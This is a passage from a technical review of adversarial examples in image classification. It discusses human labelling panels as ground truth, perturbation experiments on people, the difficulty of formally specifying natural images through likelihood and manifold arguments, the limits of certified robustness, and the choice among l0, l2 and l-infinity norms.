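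We can say that people mislabel an image only if something other than their answers determines the true label. For an unedited photograph, that can be the object in front of the camera. Henderson and colleagues mention "the dress", a photograph of a blue and black dress that many people wrongly saw as white and gold. The original object can't always determine the label of an edited picture. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3 that is changed into a 5. If the original object determined the label, everyone who reads the edited digit as a 5 would be wrong, which is absurd. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that an altered image probably no longer matches any real scene and that it is hard to say what its true class is.

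In their own experiment, Elsayed and colleagues take the label that people gave the clean image as the ground truth, and keep the perturbation small enough that a person with no time limit would generally still give that label. Someone who sees the image for a fraction of a second can then be wrong, because the same person would answer differently after a longer look. This standard can't be used to show that people with unlimited time are wrong. Elsayed and colleagues say that anyone who wants to fool such people will need "a better ground truth signal than visual labeling by humans".

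A majority vote can be correct even when some individuals are wrong, but a perturbation that sways most voters changes the result. Dissenting votes are also not always errors. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) reviews a growing literature that treats disagreement between labellers as a sign that the item itself is ambiguous.

I think the objection is right about hurried or isolated judgements, but the definition still depends on people. For photographs, Elsayed and colleagues judge a hurried viewer's answer wrong by comparing it with an unhurried viewer's. The oracle O should therefore stand for a particular group of people under stated viewing conditions. Anyone who looks under worse conditions can be wrong by that standard.

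### Perturbations that sway people

Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people on three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They made perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that imitated the blurring of the human eye. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32 on the 0–255 scale, which is enough to notice on the screen. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns that cut short further processing, and the participant chose between the two classes.

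Adding any pattern to a picture might make it harder to recognise, so the researchers included control images, to which they added the same perturbation upside down. In the cat and dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the attacked images than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate on them than on the control images. In another condition, neither available answer was correct. For example, people had to label an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" as either a cat or a dog. In all three groups, they chose the perturbation's target class more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than make the images harder to recognise.

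The evidence that people recover when given time was thin in 2018. It was mainly the researchers' own inspection, an invitation to readers to look for themselves, and an email survey of 13 participants about one image of a spider. Several of the same researchers later ran a better check in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), giving 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. The error rate was 13.5% on the attacked images and 8.9% on the control images, so most answers were correct, but time did not remove the effect entirely. The researchers suggest that a perturbation of this size may have hidden useful parts of some pictures.

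Their main experiments used much smaller perturbations, with limits from 2 to 16 on the same scale, and did not limit viewing time. About 390 people took part in each. They saw two altered versions of one photograph and picked the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, both versions might show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards a different class, and participants picked the one that looked more like a cat. Across three such experiments, people's choices matched the networks' about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In the experiment with images like the omelette, at the smallest limit, people's choices matched on 52% of trials. The choices of a network that the researchers had not used to make the images matched on 85.3%.

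These results show that people are sensitive to perturbations that look like harmless noise, but not that people misclassify the images, because either choice was compatible with knowing that the picture showed an omelette. When participants classified single images directly, they made relatively few errors, even at a limit of 16. An input set based on class labels can therefore be sound even though its perturbations slightly influence people.

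The effects are much larger when the perturbations come from adversarially trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed pictures of animals to 119 people for 200 milliseconds and offered nine answers, such as dog, frog and crab. The l2 norm of the perturbation (the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images) was at most 30. At this limit, perturbations made on an ordinary network had little effect. With perturbations made on an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers did not match the original class. When these perturbations targeted a particular class, people chose it about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance.

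A distance of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two photographs in the collection, and random noise of that size doesn't affect people's answers. But it isn't small by the standards of robustness benchmarks. The images have 150,528 values, so the root-mean-square change per value is 30/√150,528, or about 0.077, which is about 20 on the 0–255 scale. A distance of 30 is also ten times the limit used to train the network. The experiment shows that a norm ball can contain images that look very different to people, but it doesn't show that the balls in common use contain such images.

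The participants may have been mistaken, or the images may have changed class. Gaziv and colleagues count any departure from the original label as an error, and describe the result as a disruption of human perception. Bartoldson and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that attacks on robust networks can produce invalid images, with no clear object or an object of the wrong class. The effect was much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, which favours Bartoldson and colleagues' reading. But 800 milliseconds is still a short look, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the images had changed class.

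A 2019 blog post, *Adversarial Analysis of Zhou Firestone render*, points out circular reasoning behind this dispute. Researchers stop counting an altered image as adversarial if it no longer looks like its original, so no experiment could find an adversarial example that fools people as thoroughly as it fools a network.

### Why a robust network can't replace the panel

If robust networks can predict what will sway people, perhaps one of them could label inputs more cheaply than people can. Some later work is encouraging. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) found that perturbations made on robust models of brain responses carried over to other models and produced meaningful changes, but did not test whether those changes mislead people.

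Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested the idea more directly. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers strongly disagreed. For example, one classifier might be confident that a picture showed a lion and the other that it showed a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture.

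On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, the four classifiers agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average over all four classifiers had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two being compared matches the person on every trial. The informative result is that no classifier did clearly better than the others, even on pictures about which all ten people agreed.

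A fairer test of the general idea uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while pairs of participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these classifiers did not agree with people noticeably more often. The pictures were unusual because they were chosen to be divisive, but an attack also searches for unusual pictures. A robust network may help select images for people to check, but it can't supply the final label.

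### Setting up a human panel

More raters make a majority label more reliable. If each rater independently gives the right label 85% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 6% of the time, and a majority of nine about 0.6%. The gain will be smaller in practice, because an ambiguous picture tends to mislead several people in the same way. The number of raters needed also depends on the purpose. Gaziv and colleagues required only two people per image, which is reasonable for estimating an average over many images but not for deciding the label of each one. Bartoldson and colleagues had three human raters, all from their own research team, and list this as a limitation.

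Some participants don't pay attention. Reznik and colleagues mixed in easy photographs and repeated some pictures to see whether people gave the same answer, and excluded 4 of 64 participants. Gaziv and colleagues included plain blue circles and triangles, used people's mistakes on these to estimate how often each person answered at random, and corrected the results for it.

Tramèr and colleagues count a digit as changed only if more than 70% of the raters agree on a new label. Bartoldson and colleagues add GPT-4 as a fourth rater, and accept an image as valid if two of the four raters give the original label or if one person gives it with high confidence. Both rules make it hard to declare that an attack has changed an image's label. They are sensible for proving that a norm ball is unsound, but too lenient for certifying that it is sound. If six of ten people call an attacked image of a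 cat a dog, the image doesn't count as changed under the 70% rule, even though most of them rejected the original label. A study should report such images separately as having no agreed label.

A short list of answers can make people seem to recognise more than they do. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people strange patterns that networks confidently labelled as everyday objects, and asked them to pick the network's label from a list. In one experiment with 48 possible labels, 88% of participants matched the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and found that the average participant matched the network on only about 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance.

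They then tested ten of the images with four possible answers each. When the three wrong answers were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong answers also resembled the picture, the figure fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. An orange curve that a network called a volcano, for instance, might equally be a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. With random wrong answers, people had been ruling out the ones that plainly didn't fit. A study that asks only "cat or truck?" about an adversarially altered picture of a cat could likewise overestimate how often people still see a cat.

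Participants need a "no valid label" option, which corresponds to the oracle's ⊥. If they have to guess in a ten-class task, they will be right about one time in ten even when they recognise nothing, and these lucky guesses would hide part of the difference between people and the network. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) includes a "cannot tell" option for this reason. In its images, unlike in the usual adversarial examples, the perturbation is large enough to turn the object into coloured noise, but the network still assigns the original label. Borji has tried the procedure on only five people so far. Reznik and colleagues instead had participants mark each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing, which identifies weak answers but still forces a choice.

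People who decide the correct label should be able to view the image for as long as they like. Short viewing times are useful for other questions, such as what a driver takes in at a glance. *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* reports that people classify images with altered colour, blur or noise less accurately when they have less time, so two studies with different time limits may disagree about the same images. In *LAION-C* (2025), students had 2.5 seconds to view each distorted image and received a bonus for doing well, which is a reasonable way to measure good human performance under a time limit.

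**Image size and display.** CIFAR-10 photographs are so small that people misread some of them before any attack. Borji therefore sets a lower pass mark on clean images for CIFAR-10 than for handwritten digits. Bartoldson and colleagues had raters label the attacked images and then the clean versions, to separate the effect of the attack from the difficulty of the photograph. The screen also affects what people see, particularly when perturbations are faint. Participants in the LAION-C experiment sat in a dark room at a fixed distance from the screen, whereas online participants may be using phones in daylight.

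It is also best not to show anyone the same photograph at two levels of perturbation, because a person who has seen a clear version may recognise a heavily perturbed one from memory. Borji's software prevents this. It also includes images with random noise of the same l2 norm as the adversarial perturbation, so researchers can tell whether the attack's particular pattern matters.

Some images have no agreed label for a perturbation to preserve. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) uses pictures that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. If half the human judges see a duck in the original, a tiny change may change the majority label without causing anyone to make a mistake. Ordinary photographs can be nearly as sensitive to small changes. Elsayed and colleagues show a cat that already looks somewhat like a dog, and a perturbation of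 8 on the 0–255 scale makes it look more like a dog even when people view it for a long time.

The simplest remedy is to drop originals that fail the agreement threshold. This gives clean labels but makes the test easier, since the remaining photographs are the clearest. The alternative is to keep the full spread of answers. If 60% of people see a cat before the attack and 55% afterwards, little has changed, whereas a fall from 95% to 55% is serious even though most people still answer "cat". Response times may help to find the doubtful cases. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) found that the uncertainty in people's answers was correlated with how long they took.

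### When people are the wrong standard

Human judgement should not be the ground truth when a better test exists. Henderson and colleagues give the example of malware, which remains malware however well someone disguises it. Many medical images are similar. Several doctors may agree that a mole in a photograph looks harmless, but if a biopsy finds cancer, they are wrong. The patient's tissue determines the correct diagnosis, because the task is to find out about the patient, not to describe the picture. An attacker who edits the photograph therefore doesn't change the correct diagnosis.

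We can't always expect a model to find the disease, because an edit could remove every visible sign of it from the image. Neither a person nor a model could then do better than guess. Doctors can still judge whether the altered image contains enough evidence for a diagnosis, even though the biopsy determines the correct one.

Some ordinary image labels also depend on facts that most people don't know. ImageNet, the large photograph collection behind many of these experiments, has 1,000 classes, including dog breeds such as the Chesapeake Bay retriever. Elsayed and colleagues merged some of its classes into six familiar ones, and Gaziv and colleagues used nine, so that ordinary participants could answer. Their results therefore don't show whether a perturbation turns one breed into another. Testing this would require raters who know the breeds, and for the clean photographs, the dog's pedigree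 might be a better source for the label than a rater's judgement.

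## Why natural-looking images are hard to specify formally

A panel of people can judge whether a few thousand images look natural, but an attack program or a proof has to handle every image in the input set. Researchers would therefore like a formal specification, a mathematical rule that gives the same answers as the panel. The rule has to classify every possible list of pixel values, including those that nobody has ever seen. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10^7,398 possible images. The rule also has to be simple enough for a program to search the set for damaging inputs or prove that there are none.

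A norm ball can be defined around any image and is easy to search, but it matches human judgement only roughly. A program cannot apply the existing definitions of a "natural image". *Recomposed realities* (2025) cites one that includes any photograph of any scene taken with a regular camera, and another that includes images whose statistical structure resembles what human vision is adapted to. The camera definition depends on an image's origin, which nobody can determine from the pixels, because a careful edit might produce exactly the values a camera would have recorded. The statistical definition is incomplete until someone specifies which statistics matter.

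### A distance that agrees with people

Tramèr and colleagues ask what it would take for a distance between images to agree with human labels. They call a distance *aligned* with the labelling oracle O if every image with the same label as x is closer to x than every image with a different label. In symbols, whenever O(x) = O(x₁) = y and O(x₂) ≠ y,

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

The usual norms for measuring the distance between images aren't aligned with human perception. In one example, replacing the bird in a photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by an l2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same l2 size is imperceptible, yet the l2 norm puts both altered images at the same distance from the original.

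Lemma 4 of "Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations" states that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle, the function that gives each image its true label. A distance is aligned if every image is closer to images with the same true label than to images with a different one. Such a distance can be used to classify images. For example, if the only classes are cat and truck, a new image q can be labelled by comparing it with one labelled photograph of each, a cat c and a truck t. If dist(q, c) is smaller than dist(q, t), q is a cat, and otherwise it is a truck.

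If people would call q a cat, then q has the same label as c and a different label from t. Alignment, with x = q, guarantees that dist(q, c) < dist(q, t), so the procedure outputs "cat". If people would call q a truck, the same argument gives "truck". The argument depends only on q's label, so it holds whether q is a cartoon, a blurred snapshot or the product of an attack. Ten labelled photographs and an aligned distance would therefore solve CIFAR-10 classification, including for adversarial examples.

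The proof also works in the other direction. Given a perfect classifier f, we can define the distance between two images as 0 if f gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned, although it is 0 between any two images of cats, however different they look.

To the extent that people label images consistently, an aligned distance exists, namely the one that is 0 between images with the same label and 1 between images with different labels. But researchers want such a distance so that they can find out whether a classifier is right, and the lemma implies that anyone who had one would already have a perfect classifier. They could instead use an approximate distance taken from an existing network, but it would contain that network's mistakes, and an attacker could search for them.

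### What a small ball can still do

Alignment is a much stronger condition than most robustness studies need, because it constrains the distances between all images. For example, a photograph of a black cat on a white rug would have to be closer to one of a white cat on a black sofa than to one of a black dog on the same rug. A norm-ball study only needs the images within ε of each test image to share its label, so it can ignore images farther away.

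Tramèr and colleagues define the smallest class-changing perturbation of an image x with label y as

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }.

A ball around x with a radius below ε*(x) contains no image of another class, even if the norm is badly misaligned. It may still contain images that people can't label, because the definition of ε*(x) doesn't count them, so a study that requires every image to keep the original label may need a smaller radius. If the radius is small enough to exclude these images too, the ball is sound despite Lemma 4.

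A ball with a safe radius won't be complete. In the goldfinch example, the radius has to be below 19 to exclude the pineapple, so the ball also excludes the imperceptible noise of size 19. Finding a safe radius also requires people, because the definition of ε*(x) contains O. That radius differs between images. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a small l2 change can cover up a small object, so a single radius for a whole dataset has to be small enough for the photographs whose subjects are easiest to hide.

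### Photographs as a thin surface

Researchers can try to describe all natural images at once instead of measuring distances from one photograph at a time. According to the *manifold hypothesis*, as *3L-D* (2026) puts it, photographs concentrate near a surface whose dimension reflects the number of independent ways in which they vary, which is far lower than the number of pixels. Similarly, a crumpled sheet of paper sits in a three-dimensional room, but two numbers are enough to locate any point on the sheet.

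Image generators provide some evidence that clean images stay near a thin surface while noise spreads in every direction. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) describes a network that processes images in square patches. When each patch held 48 numbers, the network could learn to predict either the clean image or a quantity that contains noise. When each patch held 768 numbers, it could still learn to predict the clean image but failed completely at predicting the noisy quantity.

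*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites evidence that images of different classes lie on disconnected surfaces of different dimensions.

In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) found that the dimension also varies from image to image among greyscale ImageNet photographs of 64 × 64 pixels. To measure the dimension around a photograph, they added noise, had a network remove as much as it could, and measured the remaining error. Noise that resembles a plausible change to the picture is hard to remove, so a large error means that images can vary in many directions there. The dimension was low around pictures of small objects on blank backgrounds, but nearly the full 4,096 around pictures full of dense texture, even at fairly large noise levels. The description of natural images as a thin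 surface therefore hardly applies to densely textured pictures.

Even an exact dimension would not determine which images belong to the set, because it gives only the number of directions in which photographs vary. It does not specify those directions or how far from the surface an acceptable image may lie.

### Likelihood as a test of membership

A generative model comes closer to a usable rule. After training on photographs, some of these models can assign any image x a likelihood p(x), a probability density that should be high where photographs are common. One could then accept every image for which p(x) is above some threshold. Such a rule could exclude almost all possible images. Guth and colleagues used their model to estimate that, of about 10^9,860 possible greyscale images at their resolution, roughly 10^5,180 would count as ImageNet-like.

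Defining realistic images as those with high likelihood under a generative model failed an early test. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and then gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They report likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the storage each pixel value would need under a compression scheme based on the model, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 photographs not used in training averaged 3.464 bits, and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the gap is about 3,300 bits, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of nearly 10^1,000 in favour of the dataset the model was not trained on.

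A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits, which scored 1.833 bits against 2.958 for clothing (fewer bits mean a higher likelihood). Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in two other kinds of generative model, and in Glow models trained on faces and on ImageNet. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that the effect is especially strong when the training images are more complex than the unfamiliar ones.

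An image can have a high likelihood and still look unnatural. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but it almost never occurs because vastly more sequences have about 900 heads. Very simple images can also be individually likely yet almost never appear. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, steered image generators towards their regions of highest likelihood and got blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the settings. The training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a picture raised its likelihood, and for a model of faces, the likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image.

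Rejecting images that are too likely, as well as those that are too unlikely, would exclude some of these. But in the test set of Guth and colleagues, the most likely photographs, which were sparse, were about 10^14,000 times as likely as the least likely, which were dense textures. If a rule accepts all of these photographs, an attacker who starts from a sparse one could reduce its likelihood by thousands of orders of magnitude and still pass. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also notes that there are several ways to define a "typical" image, that they can lead to very different decisions, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

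The result also depends on the model. Guth and colleagues trained two copies of their model on separate halves of the data, and with 100,000 images each, the copies gave nearly identical likelihoods. But a model trained differently can give different results. *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) presents one that does slightly better than theirs on average likelihood but gives high likelihoods to sharp images and low likelihoods to blurry images and regular geometric patterns. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) ranks ImageNet photographs by scores based on a third model. One picture labelled "hammerhead shark", of an apparent great white with digitally added sabre teeth, was among the lowest-ranked examples at a high setting of the parameter ω but not at lower settings.

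Li and colleagues argue that better models won't solve the problem, because p(x) alone can't show whether x came from somewhere else. That requires comparing p(x) with the likelihood of x under the alternative source, and a model of photographs contains no information about that source. Density also depends on how the image is encoded. Storing the square of each pixel value instead of the value itself stretches some regions of the space and compresses others, which can change which of two images has the higher density even though the images themselves are the same.

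In one experiment, Li and colleagues made a statistical model of ImageNet features fit the training data progressively worse, and it got steadily better at detecting outside images. They also found that a diffusion transformer, a modern type of image generator, could fail badly at this task.

Work from 2026 still treats the problem as open. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several attempts to correct the likelihood and proposes a test that judges a batch of images together, but a set of realistic inputs must include or exclude each image individually. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, restores the expected ordering on standard benchmarks by keeping a bank of accepted images and adding stronger perturbations to inputs that resemble the bank less. The method works even when the generative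 model receives only meaningless noise in place of the input. This suggests that the method's success comes mostly from the comparison with the bank, which still requires choosing a measure of similarity to trust.

### Detectors and the attacker's reply

Another approach is to train a network to recognise images that don't belong. Most such detectors use a classifier's confidence or its internal features, and Li and colleagues show why this often fails even without an attacker. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard detector based on the network's features scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the network's training hadn't required it to tell dogs from cats. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, detectors based on their outputs missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when set to accept 95% of familiar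 ones.

The most direct way to let a network output ⊥, as the oracle does, is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network then correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, so the extra class worked only for objects similar to its training examples.

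An attacker makes matters worse. A detector can learn to spot a fixed method of attack, but attackers who know the detector can simply add it to their search. If g(x′) is the detector's score and τ its threshold, they look for an image with

f(x′) ≠ y and g(x′) ≥ τ.

Gilmer and colleagues write that Carlini and Wagner broke many published detectors in this setting, and that three studies together showed that 18 defences of various kinds were weaker than their designers had reported. Using a detector as the specification also means that any image that exploits its mistakes counts as a legitimate input, so those mistakes change which images the classifier has to get right.

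### The dimension study of 2026

Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that networks would assign to a class with high confidence. They started from random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that most increased a network's confidence in the class, stopping when it passed 90%. They measured the dimension of the resulting images in two ways.

Their main measure, the *participation ratio*, finds the independent directions in which a set of images varies and computes

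d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

where λ₁ is the variance in one direction, λ₂ the variance in another, and so on. If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, d equals k. The other measure compares each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more alike as the dimension grows. It gives too low a figure unless the sample is huge, so the researchers report it as a lower bound for the networks.

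These measures gave about 3,060 and at least 500 dimensions for a standard CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 and 20 for the photographs of a class. Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones tended to have lower dimensions, but even the most robust had about 250 and 150. For a standard ImageNet network, the participation ratio exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528 dimensions, while the photographs in a class had about 20.

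Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. Ordinary photographs score about 0.3 against a simple description, and white noise scores about 0.25. The search found images that looked like noise but scored at least 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom". It also found images that scored as high for a string of random letters. A definition of bedroom pictures based on CLIP's score would therefore include an immense number of noise images, many of which score higher than pictures of real bedrooms.

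The comparison between 10 and 3,060 needs care because the 10 comes from photographs in a dataset, and people would accept many other images. They recognise cats in drawings, in oddly coloured prints and behind a layer of speckles. They also still see a cat after tiny changes to any of the 3,072 values, so the set of images they accept contains a small ball around each clear photograph and therefore has, in the strict mathematical sense, all 3,072 dimensions.

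These small changes barely affect the participation ratio. If noise adds 2% to the total variance, spread evenly over all directions, the ratio rises only from 10 to about 10.4. Drawings and recoloured images might raise it more, but the study did not measure them. The ratio also depends on how the images are sampled. A standard network is highly confident about most dataset photographs, so if its accepted images were drawn only from those photographs, its ratio would also be near 10. Part of the gap therefore comes from comparing photographs with the results of a search that starts from noise. A fair comparison would need the same search with people judging the images.

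The study also found that noise images had to change less to enter a network's accepted set when that set had a higher dimension. Salvatore and colleagues see this as a geometric cause of adversarial examples, since a set that nearly fills the space is close to every image. But the two measurements are not independent. If a search stops soon after leaving its random starting point, the resulting images are still almost random, and their measured dimension is high because random images vary in nearly every direction.

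A network's confidence is still not an adequate specification of natural-looking images, because the standard network labels noise as "cat", a mistake anyone can see at a glance. In two of the more robust networks, a few classes produced recognisable horses, dogs or deer, with participation ratios from 80 to 307, but most of the images still looked like noise.

### What a proof leaves out

Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification on every permitted input. For a program that sorts numbers, the specification is that the output contains the same numbers as the input, in increasing order. For an image classifier, the equivalent specification would be that f(x) = O(x) for every image x to which the oracle assigns a class. No verification tool can use this specification, because O stands for a group of people. Anyone who could write O as a program could use that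 program as the classifier.

Researchers settle instead for certifying robustness in norm balls around test images. Even this is difficult, because computing robustness exactly within a norm ball is NP-hard in general, as Gilmer and colleagues note, so no known algorithm is efficient on all large cases.

The substitute covers only images inside the balls, and it depends on knowing the correct label at the centre of each one. When a system is in use, new images arrive without labels, so a verifier can show that the classifier's answer stays constant near a new image, but not that the answer is correct. If an attacker submits an image that lies outside every ball in the original test, and the classifier gets it wrong, the verifier may prove only that small changes to the image won't correct the error.

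A classifier's answers can also be provably constant because it ignores features that determine the true label, as with the certified digit classifier that kept its answers while the digits changed. Tramèr and colleagues also built a small mathematical example of this failure. Each input has a feature x₁, equal to +0.5 or −0.5, whose sign is the true label. Another feature, x₂, equals +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in the real world. In the cleaned-up dataset, however, x₂ agrees with the label about 99% of the time under one choice of the example's settings. A classifier that looks only at x₂ then scores about 99% on the dataset, and no change of up to 0.99 in each feature can alter its answer. But a change of just over 0.5 in x₁ reverses the true label, so an attacker can make this classifier wrong on every input without leaving the certified ball. Its test accuracy and certificate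 would both look excellent, so to discover the fault someone would have to ask the oracle to label altered inputs inside the ball.

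## Choosing a norm and a radius

Nobody can write down the set of natural-looking images, so most studies use a norm ball around each test image instead. Researchers have to choose a norm to measure the perturbation and a radius ε to limit it. Three norms are in common use, and which of two changes is larger often depends on the norm.

### The same changes in three norms

Let δ be the list of changes to an image's values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the norms as follows:

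- The **l0** norm is the number of pixels that change, however much each one changes.
- The **l2** norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).
- The **l-infinity** norm is the largest change to any single value, max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|).

When measuring l0, Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once if any of its three values changes. Some other attacks count each value separately, which can make the l0 figure three times as large. Strictly, l0 is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same.

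The table applies all three to a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 values.

| Change | l0 (pixels) | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 8/255 | 1,024 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Ten pixels go from black to white | 10 | 5.48 | 1 |
| A picture with a black left half and a white right half moves one pixel sideways | 32 | 9.80 | 1 |
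| A picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves one pixel sideways | 1,024 | 55.4 | 1 |

In the first row, the l2 norm is 8/255 × √3,072 = 1.74. Turning ten pixels white changes 30 values by 1 each, so the l2 norm is √30 = 5.48. Moving the half-and-half picture changes one column of 32 pixels, or 96 values, so the l2 norm is √96 = 9.80.

When a photograph is shifted by one pixel, the size of the change depends on how much neighbouring pixels differ. If the typical (root-mean-square) difference is 0.1, the shift has an l2 norm of about 5.5. Its l-infinity norm is the largest difference between neighbouring pixels, which is at least 0.1, so an l-infinity limit of 8/255 (about 0.03) rules out the shift.

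The faint change to every value is the smallest change in the table by l-infinity, but ties for the largest by l0. By l2, it is about the same size as one white dot.

### Precision, and the 3 that becomes a 7

Goodfellow and colleagues made the original argument for l-infinity, which is based on file precision. An 8-bit file can't record changes smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white, so a classifier has no reason to respond to them. Because the file rounds each value separately, a perturbation disappears only if its largest single change is this small.

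They also showed how such tiny changes add up. A linear classifier multiplies each of the n values in an image by a weight and adds the results. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that helps the attack, the total changes by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. With 3,072 values, an average weight size of 0.05 and ε = 1/255, the total changes by about 0.6. Changing one value by the same ε would typically move the total by 0.0002. A larger image has more values to change, so the total can move further while the l-infinity norm stays at 1/255.

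The precision argument doesn't support the radii researchers use. A change of 8/255 is eight steps on the file's scale, so the file records it exactly. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the choice of l-infinity "reasonable but arbitrary". It adds that a change of ε to one corner pixel has the same l-infinity norm as a change of ε to the whole picture, although the two don't look equally large.

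Another argument for l-infinity is that it prevents an attacker from turning one class into another. The lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow, 2016) shows three perturbations with an l2 norm of 3.96. One changes the image's true class, one is random and leaves the class unchanged, and one produces an image that belongs to no class. The lecture describes this norm as small and gives 7 as typical. MNIST digits have 28 × 28 = 784 values, so changing each by 0.25 gives an l2 norm of 0.25 × 28 = 7. An l2 ball large enough to contain these typical attacks therefore also contains digits of other classes.

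An l-infinity ball seems to avoid this. Turning a 3 into a 7 requires erasing or drawing strokes, which means changing some pixels almost completely. A perturbation with an l2 norm of 3.96 can flip about 16 pixels between black and white, but if no pixel may change by more than 0.25, the attacker can only add faint grey strokes or slightly fade the existing ones.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, object to a version of this comparison that Goodfellow had made earlier. It set an l2 ball of radius 3.96, which contains both a 3 and a 7, against an l-infinity ball of radius 3.96/28 ≈ 0.14, which seemed to block the change. But for any perturbation r of an image with d values,

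‖r‖∞ ≤ ‖r‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖r‖∞.

The l2 ball in the comparison therefore contains the whole l-infinity ball, which in high dimensions fills only a tiny fraction of the l2 ball's volume. As expected from its size, the l2 ball contains more class changes.

Fawzi and colleagues suggest comparing balls of equal volume. In high dimensions, an l-infinity ball of radius ε has the same volume as an l2 ball of radius about 0.48 × ε√d. To match the volume of the l2 ball of radius 3.96, the l-infinity radius has to rise from 0.14 to about 0.3.

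Even then, they expect l-infinity to be the better choice for digits, because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper. They don't expect this to hold for pictures with intermediate shades. As a counterexample, they draw a basketball, a soccer ball and an umbrella so that every pixel differs by less than 0.11 between any two of the pictures. The l-infinity ball of radius 0.11 around the basketball contains the other two pictures. The l2 ball of equal volume excludes them, because many pixels differ at once. They conclude that the best norm depends on the application.

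### Smooth distances and proofs from noise

The l2 norm came first, in the 2013 search for the shortest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label. That search minimised

c · ‖x − x′‖₂² + loss(x′),

where the loss is small when the network gives x′ the chosen label. It repeated the calculation for different values of c to find the closest successful image. The squared l2 norm suits this method because it varies smoothly with every pixel, so an optimiser can follow its slope. The l-infinity norm responds only to the largest change, and l0 moves in jumps.

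The l2 norm also gives a simple direction of attack. For a linear classifier, the most damaging step of a given l2 length follows the gradient, so influential pixels change more than unimportant ones. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective* uses the l2 norm for this reason. Under an l-infinity limit, the most damaging step changes every pixel by the same amount, including pixels that hardly matter.

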